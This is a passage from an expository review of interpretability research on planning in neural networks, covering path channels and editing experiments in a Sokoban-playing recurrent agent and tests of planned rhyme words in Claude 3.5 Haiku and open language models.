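Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, making 96 in total, and each channel holds one number per square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 and labelled 59 as path channels, which store moves: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 that combine several directions. A high value at a square in a box-right channel means that the network's plan includes pushing a box right from that square. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps away, so the network can store two different pushes from one square, for boxes that cross it at different times. Of the other 37 channels, eight hold only the next action, eight mostly mark targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

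Routes start as short segments near the boxes and targets. Kernels, which are small grids of convolution weights, then extend them. If R(x) is the box-right value at square x, one round of computation does roughly this:

new R(x) = squash(a·R(x − 1) + b·R(x + 1) + turns − c·[U(x) + D(x) + L(x)] − wall)

Here x − 1 and x + 1 are the squares to the left and right, and U, D and L are the values for the other three directions. The squash function keeps the result within a fixed range. The term with a extends a route forwards from a box, and the term with b extends one backwards from a target. Turns contribute less than straight extensions, so a route usually continues straight until something stops it. The term with c makes the directions at a square compete, and the wall term puts negative values at obstacles. The real network spreads this computation over many channels, layers and gates.

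The extension terms also prune failed routes. A negative value at a wall lowers the value of the square before it, which then lowers the one before that. In one 20 by 20 level, a route growing back from the target went straight at a fork, turned at a wall and ran into another wall. Negative values spread back to the fork, and the route grew in the other direction until it met the route coming from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the values at the second wall positive, the planned route went straight through it.

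They repeated this edit on cases from 512 levels in which part of a route had suddenly faded next to a negative value. The edit stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They suggest the lower figure reflects other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as competition between directions.

To test the competition, they built a level with two equally good routes for a box, down then right or right then down. Both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. Removing the connections between the two directions left both routes active.

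### What the weights explain about earlier results

Bush and colleagues had seen decoded plans grow from both ends and concluded that the agent had learned "parallelized bidirectional planning". The kernels confirm that routes grow this way. They would also extend an edited first step into a longer route, which explains why the team's probes could decode a whole detour after such an edit.

The mechanism also helps explain the gain from extra thinking steps. A convolution can extend a route by only one square, so building a long route or pruning a long dead end takes more rounds. This fits the earlier finding that the number of thinking steps a level needs depends more on the length of its solution than on how many positions A\* explores.

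Extra thinking time does not always help. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested the network on zigzag levels. It solved them up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones, however many thinking steps it had. The later analysis found that the values in the path channels fade as a route gets longer. Multiplying the weights of the kernels that maintain the routes by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. So on the larger zigzags, the network would fail the thinking-step test because its stored route fades, even though it is still planning.

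Bush and colleagues trained their own agents, so the account may not fit those agents in every detail. However, Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and extension kernels in four more separately trained DRC(3,3) networks, and competition between directions in most of them. Networks of other types, or trained on other games, may work differently. Bush and colleagues consider Sokoban unusually well suited to planning from both ends.

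### Erasing the stored routes

If the path channels carry the plan from one move to the next, erasing their memory should do more damage than erasing the memory of other channels. At each step, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the stored values in a group of channels with values the network had computed from the previous board alone, starting with an empty memory. This kept whatever the network could work out in a single step but erased everything older. The table shows how much the solve rate fell on medium-difficulty levels.

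| Channels that lost their memory | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels, chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The comparison between the two groups of 37 channels matters most, because erasing more channels would probably do more damage whatever they stored. Erasing the path channels' memory did about four times as much harm as erasing the other group's. This supports the earlier conclusion from probes and edits that the agent carries a plan in its memory and depends on it. The other channels still matter, and Taufeeque and colleagues think some of them store information for heuristics that influence the network's moves.

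### When a high editing score is misleading

Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels directly, at 10,000 points during play, to make the agent take a different action. They counted an edit as successful if any of the alternative actions worked, so the comparable probe scores are the best-case ones from 2024.

| What the edit changes | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, copied across the board | 99.7% |
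| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box directions, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent directions, using a probe | 20.7% |

The edit with the highest success rate is the weakest evidence of planning. It changes channels that contain only the action the network has already chosen, in the form its final layers use to produce a move, so it overrides that choice without changing the route that led to it. Even an agent that follows a simple heuristic has activations near its output that determine its next action. A tester who looked for the edit with the highest success rate could therefore get close to 100% on an agent with no plan.

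The box-movement score also measures only one action. It is better evidence because the same channels predict moves many steps ahead, but it does not show that the agent carried out the rest of the edited route. A tester can check this by editing the plan once and watching whether the agent follows it without further edits. In the earlier level with two equally good paths, the agent followed the edited path to the end after an edit on the first step only. That single example is closer to the definition of a causally used plan than a 99.7% success rate at changing the next action.

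The probes may have scored lower because a probe gives weight to any channel that helps it predict a move, whether the network uses that channel to choose the move or the channel is only correlated with it. An edit along the probe's vector changes both kinds of channel. Half of the numbers that the 2024 direction probes used came from the cell state, the network's longer-term memory. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state at the start of each step with its average, performance fell by about 21%. Doing the same to the output grids left the network unable to solve any level. The probes may therefore have relied partly on copies of the plan that the network hardly uses.

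This explanation matters little for the box edits. The margins of error for 86.3% and 82.5% overlap, and the channel edits were apparently on medium-difficulty levels while the probe edits were on hard ones. For the agent's own moves, the gap is much larger. The channel edits show that the agent's represented directions substantially affect its behaviour, whereas the 2024 edits had suggested they had little influence. The 53.2% figure is probably an underestimate, because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was.

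The weights support the earlier view that the network plans the boxes' routes before the agent's. The network copies each box's route into the agent-movement channels, shifted by one square to where the agent must stand to push. It then works out how the agent can walk to the box.

### Does the agent search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the agent does not search. In *Interpreting learned search*, they call the same network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself optimises for a goal. They also describe its path values as analogous to a value function, which estimates how good a position or plan is. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues for the ICLR 2026 conference, uses the more cautious phrase "sort of a value function" but keeps the term mesa-optimizer.

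In *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about the 2024 replication, the group called the agent a mesa-optimizer before it understood the mechanism. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues had introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They defined an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it represents explicitly. A commenter on the post objected that the definition requires internal search, and asked whether the network might instead use the extra time to extract more complex features from the current board.

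To count as searching, the agent must first generate several plans, which can be partial. In the level with two equally good routes, both were active at the same time, so the agent can do this. This corrects the 2024 study, which found no sign of simultaneous plans. But the alternatives were routes for a single box. Taufeeque and colleagues say the network considers each box separately, without a unified representation of the board, and they do not show it comparing complete solutions.

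It must also select one of the plans. The competition between directions does this, and removing the connections between them stopped the selection.

The evidence that the agent evaluates predicted outcomes is weaker. Negative values at walls are a crude prediction that a route will fail, and the network uses them to prune routes. But the path values do not seem to measure how good a successful route is. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two unfinished routes for a box, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one because its last stretch was straight and reached the target with a higher value. When they left the longer route three squares short, the network chose the shorter one. It seems to choose whichever route connects first with a strong signal. This usually favours short routes, although the path values do not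 record length.

An earlier network trained on mazes shows how little the word "optimizer" may imply. It marks dead ends and works back from them until only the path between two goals is left. *A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends* calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two goals. But each maze has only one path between any two points, so the network never has to decide which of two successful paths is better. The DRC agent does more because it can choose between two working routes, though it does not reliably choose the better one.

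The agent therefore performs at most a limited form of search, over routes for individual boxes. The 2024 conclusion still fits the evidence if "search" means comparing complete solutions by their predicted value, but it is too strong if partial routes count, as they did under the study's own definition. The evidence also doesn't support calling the agent a mesa-optimizer, because nobody has found an explicit objective that it uses to score its plans. Anyone writing a rule against planning by search would have to decide whether competition between partial routes counts.

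The mechanism also explains why the 2024 study's failure to find plan values was weak evidence against search. Its value probe tested for the network's overall forecast of reward, but the network encodes the strength of a route in the path values themselves. A direct test of comparison would require changing the network's estimate of a route without changing the route, which is difficult because the same number marks a square as part of a route and determines whether the network selects that route.

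How the agent chooses the order of the boxes is still unknown, and Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain how or when the network switches from one box to another. They also found that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, sometimes changed the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The network seems to use some of its unlabelled channels more on difficult levels, so these channels may be part of the explanation. In the earlier example, where thinking time made the agent push box A before box C, analysis of the weights has not yet established whether the agent compared the two orders or simply applied a heuristic to a more complete set of routes.

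## 2025: changing the planned rhyme word in a language model

The DRC agent stores its plan square by square, so researchers could guess where to look for it. A language model has no board, and its actions are words. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the plan seems to be a single word. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, finishes a rhyming couplet. They supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

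### Improvising a line or planning its ending

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The model cannot change earlier words, so by the end of a line, the words already written limit which endings make sense.

An improvising model would choose each word to fit the words so far and consider the rhyme only at the last word, where it could easily fail to find one that fits. For example, after "His hunger was like a starving", the last word should name something that can starve and rhyme with "grab it", and hardly any English word except "rabbit" does both. A planning model would pick "rabbit" first and then choose words that lead up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) calls this implicit planning, in which a model chooses the next token to prepare for a later one it has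 predicted.

The finished couplet cannot show whether the model planned the rhyme or improvised it, because both methods can produce the same line. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers set out to show that the model did not plan. They expected it to improvise, using one pathway for meaning and another for rhyme that would meet at the last word. Their expectations give no reason to suspect that they read a plan into the results, though their tools could still have misled them.

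### Features and the replacement model

The researchers used a method that produces its own candidates for what information to look for, whereas probes would have required them to guess in advance. In each layer of a language model, attention heads move information between tokens, and then a block of artificial neurons processes the information at each token. Most of these neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore built a replacement model, a copy of the network that replaces the neurons with more interpretable features, like those Lin and colleagues found in a chess network.

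If x is the list of activations at a token, feature i has the activation

aᵢ = wᵢ · x if this is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise

The feature then adds aᵢ × dᵢ to the network's later activations, where dᵢ is a list of output weights. The score wᵢ · x has the same form as a probe's score, but no one specifies in advance what the feature should detect. Training adjusts wᵢ and dᵢ so that the features together reproduce the neurons' output. It also penalises active features, so only about a hundred are active at any one token. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts in which it is active, so a "rabbit" feature is one they found to be active mainly in connection with that word.

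With the replacement model, researchers can trace which features raised the probability of a particular output and which earlier features activated those. The result is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they test it by editing the original model's activations. If they want feature i to have activation aᵢ′ instead of aᵢ, they add

(aᵢ′ − aᵢ) × dᵢ

Suppressing a feature means lowering its activation, usually below zero. Injecting one means giving a high activation to a feature that was inactive.

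### What was active at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues started from the word "rabbit" and traced its causes backwards. Important ones lay at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line:

1. At "it", the end of the first line, features for words that rhyme with "it" were active.
2. These activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break.
3. At the end of the second line, these in turn activated features that raise the probability of writing "rabbit".

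Other features contributed separately, including some for words with the "ab" sound of "grab".

The researchers then edited the features at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". When they injected "green", using a feature they had found in another poem, the model wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which does not rhyme with "grab it". If the model had relied mainly on a check for rhyme at the last word, that check should have made "green" less likely, but the injected word evidently outweighed any such check.

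A strong edit can force an output without changing any plan, as the edits to the DRC agent's next action did. Lindsey and colleagues checked for this by making the same edit at different tokens. Each time, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit", injected "green" and measured the probability of the final word. The edit had an effect only at the line break. If it had just pushed "green" into the output, it should have worked at least as well closer to the end of the line. The comparison is informative only because they injected "green", since the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active only at the line break and there was no planned word to suppress elsewhere.

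This control shows that the model takes information about the ending from the line break, but not that it uses the information for any word except the last.

### Changing the words before the rhyme

If the model plans towards an ending, changing the planned ending should also change the words that lead up to it. If the edits had changed only the last word, giving "His hunger was like a starving habit", the model would still have prepared a rhyme in advance, but it could have improvised everything before the rhyme. The features at the line break would then have been stored for later, like the sine values in Wu and colleagues' experiment, without guiding the rest of the line.

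Lindsey and colleagues tested this on "like", three words before "rabbit". The same "rabbit" features at the line break activated features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a", and these raised the probability of "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model replaced "like" with a word that suited a line ending in "habit". An edit that only forced the final word could not have changed this earlier word.

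They also had the model regenerate the whole second line after each edit, with 500 samples per experiment. The structure of the line changed to fit the new ending. In the Sokoban edits by Bush and colleagues, changing a later step likewise changed the agent's first push.

To see whether the effect was limited to one couplet, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In a poem about moonlight, the original second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". Injecting "green" changed it to "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and injecting "rabbit" changed it to "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In a poem about a bot named Claude, injecting "green" produced "who tried to be helpful and green".

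Chance can explain very little of this, because a line about moonlight would rarely end in "rabbit". The 70% figure probably covers both injections, or 35 successes in 50, since 70% of 25 is not a whole number. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%. The scoring seems to have been lenient, because one of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

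The ending in "hare" also suggests that the feature represents the idea of a rabbit more than the word. Injecting it might only change the subject of the line, in which case the earlier words would change to fit the new subject rather than to reach a planned ending. The position of the word is evidence against this explanation, since a change of subject could put "rabbit" anywhere in the line. Counting how often the injected word appeared before the end would be a stronger check. The result for "like" is also hard to explain by a change of subject, because the word has no particular connection with rabbits.

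### Alternatives without a demonstrated search

Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as considering several possible endings. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, and when they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". This resembles the competition between two routes for a box in the DRC agent.

The process would count as search only if the model also evaluated where each ending leads. The experiment does not show the model working out lines for both "rabbit" and "habit" and choosing the better one. The model could have chosen "rabbit" simply because the first line mentions a carrot. A heuristic that activates words matching the rhyme and the subject, then keeps the most strongly activated one, would produce the same competition between words.

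For this couplet, the planned word meets the definition of a causally used plan. Researchers could read it from the activations before the model wrote the line, and changing it altered the later words in the expected way. But the plan is very short, since the features at the line break represent possible endings and the experiment does not show that the model had also chosen the words in between. Lindsey and colleagues doubt that a more complex plan could consist of a fixed set of features, and they leave open how a model would represent one.

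### The researchers' choices and the strength of the edits

The edits were often much stronger than anything the model normally produces. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of strength "somewhat ad-hoc". Setting a feature to zero often changed the output too little, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original activation, although the formula above never produces a negative activation. They also often injected features well above their typical activation. In a separate experiment on antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues used six times the normal activation and described this as "unnatural strength".

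Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they need such strong edits because the features capture only part of the mechanism. They may be right, but strong edits can also push a network into states it never reaches in ordinary use. The position control makes this less of a worry for the rhyme, since the same edit had no effect at other tokens. A malfunctioning network would also be unlikely to produce a sensible line ending in the injected word.

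The researchers also made choices that could favour a positive result. They labelled the features by hand and grouped similar ones, which Ameisen and colleagues admit is partly subjective. They typically tried edits at different layers and used the layer with the largest effect. As a safeguard, Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups before measuring what the edits did. They also rely mainly on changes in the model's output. Some of an edit's effects on other features follow automatically from the method, so they are not independent evidence.

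### What the method misses

A replacement model does not reproduce the original perfectly. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacements for a smaller research model with 18 layers, and the largest predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, on a test set that left out the easiest tokens. When they study a particular text, they add correction terms that make the two models' outputs match exactly. They cannot interpret these terms, and matching outputs do not guarantee that the models use the same mechanism.

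The replacement model also takes its attention weights directly from the original model. Researchers can therefore use it to trace information from the line break to the end of the line, but not to explain why the original model attends to the line break.

These gaps matter most when the method finds nothing. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may have improvised, or the 30 million features may not have included one for the planned word. The 70% success rate does not show which explanation is right, because an injected ending might guide the line even in a poem where the model would not have planned one itself.

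Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried across all the tasks they studied, and they published successful cases. They call these "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in some contexts, and do not claim to know how common it is. Anthropic estimates that it takes a person a few hours to understand the mechanisms behind a prompt of only tens of words.

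The experiment also covers only one model, which outsiders cannot inspect. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, says the finding remains a "single-lab observation" until others reproduce it on independently trained models. Several groups have since tried to do so. He also notes that Lindsey and colleagues did not report how often the line break was the decisive position across poems.

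Anthropic researchers later repeated the test on a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a different method. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to turn the description back into activations. At the line break after "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and converted both versions back into activations. If Δ is the difference between the results, the edit is

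h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

where h is the list of activations at the line break, ‖h‖ is its length and α sets the strength. With a strong enough edit, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although neither rhymes with "grab it".

The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be lost in the conversion into words and back. Their result is also weaker evidence about the words before the rhyme. In their main example, the line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", which keeps the comparison and changes only the adjective and the animal. They also replaced the carrots with cheese, so the edit changed the poem's subject as well as its ending.

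Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about using their method for safety audits. They write that finding no problem in a model would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe, because there is a significant chance that the method would have missed a problem.

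## 2025 to 2026: rhyme tests on many language models

Since the "rabbit" experiment, several groups have looked for planned words in open models, whose weights anyone can download. Their results range from planning in every model tested to planning at the line break in only one.

### Separating planning from improvisation

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the rabbit experiment into a general procedure. They use interpretable features similar to those in the Claude study and test them against two criteria:

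- **Future-token encoding:** the feature's output weights, converted directly into token scores, rank a later token near the top.
- **Precursor influence:** subtracting the feature's direction at an earlier position changes the next token and at least one token on the way to the later one, and removes the later token from the text.

The model is planning if a feature meets both criteria, and improvising if a feature encodes the later token but has an effect only immediately before the model writes that token. Nainani and colleagues answer "can't say" when the later token already appears in the prompt or the edit produces nonsense.

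They tested Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers. With about 16,000 features per layer and a text of 100 tokens, checking every feature at every token would take about 42 million tests (the paper gives 4.2 million, apparently a slip). The procedure therefore narrows the search:

1. Find a set of 20,000 to 30,000 feature activations that accounts for at least 60% of the model's prediction of the next token.
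2. Keep those that encode a later token, and group the ones that encode the same token at the same layer and position.
3. Subtract each group, let the model write the text again and check for precursor influence.
4. For groups that pass, work backwards to the earliest position where the edit still removes the later token.

Gemma-2-2B followed the line about the carrot with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where they combined with features for sounds and for compulsion, as in "had to grab". The model seems to have improvised a rhyme that Claude would have planned, although the evidence is a single couplet.

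For a second test, Nainani and colleagues used the first 60 short Python exercises that the instruction-tuned version of the model (further trained to follow instructions) solved. The procedure labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and was inconclusive for the other 36. In one planning case, the model had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which Python numbers as item 1. When the researchers suppressed features for "1" just after the model wrote "sorted", the model closed the bracket early and left out the sorting rule.

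Another case shows a weakness in the criteria. The model had to write a function for the n-th tetrahedral number, and the procedure traced its plan for a "2" in the formula back to the word "find" near the start of the prompt. That word seems to come from the instruction to find the n-th tetrahedral number. A language model's activations at a token depend only on the text up to that token, so at "find" the model had not yet read which number to compute. The edit removed the "2" from the code, but it cannot have removed a plan for this formula. As with the chess network, inserting a different plan would be a stronger test than deleting one.

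The base model, which had no instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. Six failures spread at random over the 24 tasks would all fall on planning tasks about 1% of the time, but the planning tasks may just be harder. On the tetrahedral task, the base model had features for the correct "2" and for an incorrect minus sign, and suppressing the minus sign gave the right formula. Two candidates therefore competed, as with "rabbit" and "habit", but there is no sign that the model evaluated where each would lead.

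### Forward and backward planning

*What's the plan?* covers far more models, 23 in all, from Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. Each has between 1 and 32 billion weights. The paper divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model represents a later word, or a property such as its rhyme, before writing it. In backward planning, the model uses that representation to choose the words leading up to the later one.

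The researchers had Claude write 1,050 opening lines, 105 for each of ten rhyme families such as "-ing" and "-ight". They used 85 lines from each family to calculate steering directions and 20 for testing. To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", for example, they averaged the activations h at one token and layer over each set of lines and took the difference:

s = 1.5 × (mean h for "pain" rhymes − mean h for "sick" rhymes)

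They then added s to the activations at the same place in a new line. Averaging removes most of what is specific to individual lines and leaves what the rhyme family shares. The method doesn't require a replacement model or hand-labelled features.

Given the opening line of a couplet, "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Steering it towards an "-ain" rhyme made it favour "sun and rain" after "enduring", so the steering changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

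To measure forward planning, the researchers generated 1,000 second lines for each pair of rhyme families and counted how many had the new rhyme. In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the correct one. To measure backward planning, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, leaving something like "And stood for years, enduring every", and had the model fill in the ending. Without the first line, the model should favor the intended rhyme family only if the remaining words make that rhyme more likely. All 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, and the rates for steered lines were close to those for unsteered ones.

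Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, usually in the lower layers. This is weak evidence of forward planning, because the edit may only change the model's record of the word it has to rhyme with, as if someone had replaced "brick" with "rain" in the prompt. A model that looked up the rhyme only at the end of the second line would respond the same way.

The results of the backward measure are harder to explain by improvisation, but they do not show how early the model began preparing for the rhyme. For example, "Bathed in a golden" leads to "light" whether the model chose "light" at the start of the line or two words before the end. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads carried most of the rhyme information into the second line, and they usually affected the output only near the end of that line. Copying the steered activations of these two heads into an unsteered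 run reproduced between 59% and 93% of the steering effect in four couplets.

### Choosing "a" or "an" before the answer

English articles give a simpler test of backward planning. A model asked "What large mammal is endangered?" could answer "an elephant" or "a whale". It has to write the article before the noun, so it can reliably choose the right article only if it has already represented something about the noun.

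*What's the plan?* includes 500 questions for 20 intended answers, arranged in pairs of one noun that takes "a" and one that takes "an". To steer from "elephant" to "whale", the researchers subtracted the average activations for 13 questions about elephants from those for 13 questions about whales, then added 1.5 times the difference at a single token near the end of a new question. In all 23 models, steering towards a noun that takes "a" made "a" more common and "an" less common, and steering the other way did the opposite. Steering also made the target noun more common. But when a question strongly suggested one answer, steering towards the other noun produced that noun much less often than questions written for it did.

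This result has another possible explanation. The questions about whales differ from those about elephants in both the noun and the article, so the steering direction may contain a separate signal for "a". That signal could change the article first, and the article could then determine the noun, since the model might avoid the ungrammatical "a elephant".

A small experiment with Gemma 3 27B addresses this problem. One question was how many keys are left if there were seven and four were lost. The answer begins "Now there", so the model must choose "are" or "is" before giving the number. On this question, steering towards the answer "1" made the model write "is" in 93% of attempts and "1" in 58%. When the researchers put "is" into the prompt, the model never wrote "1", so the change of verb could not explain the change of number. But the keys question was unusually easy to steer. Across all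 the test questions whose answer was three, steering produced "1" only 9% of the time.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) edited features for the noun alone to avoid mixing it with the article. They gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". Only the 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the two smallest always chose "a".

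In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is" and activated other features that promote "an". Setting the noun features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the noun features by five made "an" much more likely, but boosting randomly chosen features did not help. When Hanna and Ameisen held all other features fixed, boosting the noun features had much less effect, so most of the noun features' influence passed through later features rather than directly to the output.

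The smaller models often had the information they needed but did not use it for the earlier word. In a similar counting task, they gave the right number after the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog". This pattern is what forward planning without backward planning would look like. In the 14B model, "accountant" meets the definition of a causally used plan, though the plan extends only one word past the next word.

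### Changed words that do not prepare the rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen then tested the same models on 985 opening lines of couplets. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but it seemed to look up the rhyme late rather than plan the whole line. Near the end of the second line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active and directed attention heads back to the end of the first line. These heads then brought the rhyme sound forward.

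Edits to the models' features support this account. Boosting the line-ending features early in the second line made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two words sooner than usual. Suppressing them cut the rhyming rate below 20% in couplets that the larger models normally rhymed.

To change the rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the first line's rhyme features and injected those from another couplet at seven times their original activation. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The researchers also counted the tokens that the edited and unedited second lines shared before they diverged. As a baseline, they used the variation between runs that comes from sampling tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one. The edit changed the words before the rhyme more than random sampling did in the 8B and 14B models, but not in the 0.6B and 1.7B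 models.

If a model plans backward, editing its planned rhyme should change the earlier words in the line, and those changes should make the new rhyme easier to reach. To test the second requirement, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the edited and unedited lines, then had the model complete both while they steered it towards the new rhyme. It reached the new rhyme about equally often from either line, so the edit had changed the earlier words without making them lead more clearly to that rhyme.

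Hanna and Ameisen did find some preparation over shorter distances. In a minority of couplets, a "night" feature was active in the 14B model before it wrote "in the night". When they boosted such features in fragments of children's stories, the model sometimes produced suitable phrases, such as "recurring dream" for "dream". But only about 10% of its outputs were coherent, contained the intended word and used wording that prepared for it. They conclude that forward planning develops before backward planning as models grow, and that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14B model.

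### Replacing the activations at the line break

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the planned word was active at the line break. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested whether 14 Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, with up to 70 billion weights, use the same position.

The researchers first trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did clearly better than one at the first word of the second line. In the Gemma models, this gap grew from 11 percentage points in the model with 1 billion weights to 38 points in the one with 27 billion. In ordinary text, probes for a word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The models therefore seem to carry information about a later word forward when the text calls for a rhyme, but this does not show that they use it at the line break.

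To test that, Ma and Rui used activation patching with pairs of lines that differ only in their last word. In one pair, the lines end in "a sudden sense of fright" and "a sudden sense of fear". They ran the model on the "fright" version but replaced its activations at one token with those from the "fear" version. If the model uses the rhyme information at that token, its second line should end in a word such as "appear". The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they replaced the activations in every layer.

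| Model | Replaced at the original rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The ten smaller models also showed little or no effect at the line break, with rates of 7% or less. Only Gemma-3-27B relies substantially on the line break. The other models in the table, including these ten, continue to take the rhyme from the first line's last word while writing the second line.

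Replacing activations one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B showed that the original rhyme word controls the ending in the lower layers. Around layer 30 of 62, the rhyme word's influence falls sharply and the line break's rises. Five attention heads carry most of the information from the rhyme word to the line break. Replacing only what these heads carried from the rhyme word changed the rhyme in 57% of attempts, compared with 63% for replacing all activations at the line break in the best single layer.

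Each rate comes from five pairs of lines with 20 samples each, so the exact figures are uncertain. The margin of error for the 63% runs from 48% to 78%. The difference between 67% and almost zero is still too large to be due to chance in sampling within these pairs. But the prompts supplied the first few words of the second line, and Ma and Rui scored only its rhyme, so their result concerns forward planning and doesn't show whether Gemma-3-27B chooses the intervening words to suit the ending.

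Jacopin also found no evidence of planning at the line break in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. He suppressed features for the natural rhyme and injected a feature for a different word at each token in turn. In one example, the last line was "And found a hidden passage", with only the rhyme word missing. Injecting the feature for "around" raised that word's probability from about 5 in 100 million to 46%, but only when he injected it at the final token before the rhyme.

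Jacopin first presented this as a replication of the Claude finding. In a July 2026 correction, he reported that the same edit at the line break has no effect in these models. A successful edit just before the rhyme word is weak evidence of planning, as are the edits to the Sokoban agent's next action.

### Why the verdicts differ

The table summarises the tests on rhyme.

| Study | Edit | Position | Verdict |
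|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Subtract features for the later word | Any earlier token | Gemma-2-2B improvises |
| *What’s the plan?* | Add the difference between two rhyme families | Last word or line break, whichever works better | All 23 models plan |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Suppress one set of rhyme features and boost another | End of the first line | Larger Qwen-3 models prepare a rhyme but seldom lead up to it |
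| Ma and Rui | Replace the activations | Last word and line break separately | Only Gemma-3-27B relies on the line break |
| Jacopin | Suppress and inject features | Every token in turn | Edits work only just before the rhyme |

Much of the disagreement is about what a successful edit at the last word of the first line shows. *What's the plan?* counts it as forward planning, whereas Ma and Rui take it to mean that the model is still using the original rhyme word. Their measurements mostly agree. In *What's the plan?*, steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, and Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2 9B. Neither study can determine whether activations at the last word represent a planned ending or only the sound to be matched, because replacing "fright" with "fear" changes both.

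The type of edit also affects what a result means. Steering adds a direction to the model's activations and tests whether the resulting state can change the output, even if the model seldom gets into that state by itself. Patching replaces activations with those from a similar text and tests whether the output depends on information the model normally stores there. A model could therefore respond to steering but not to patching.

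That does not explain the results at the line break. When Ma and Rui repeated their test with steering, they found the same pattern in the three largest models. Steering at the line break worked in Gemma-3-27B and had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Where it worked, steering succeeded 85% to 95% of the time, while patching peaked at 63%. With a pass mark of 80%, steering would pass and patching would fail at the same position in the same model.

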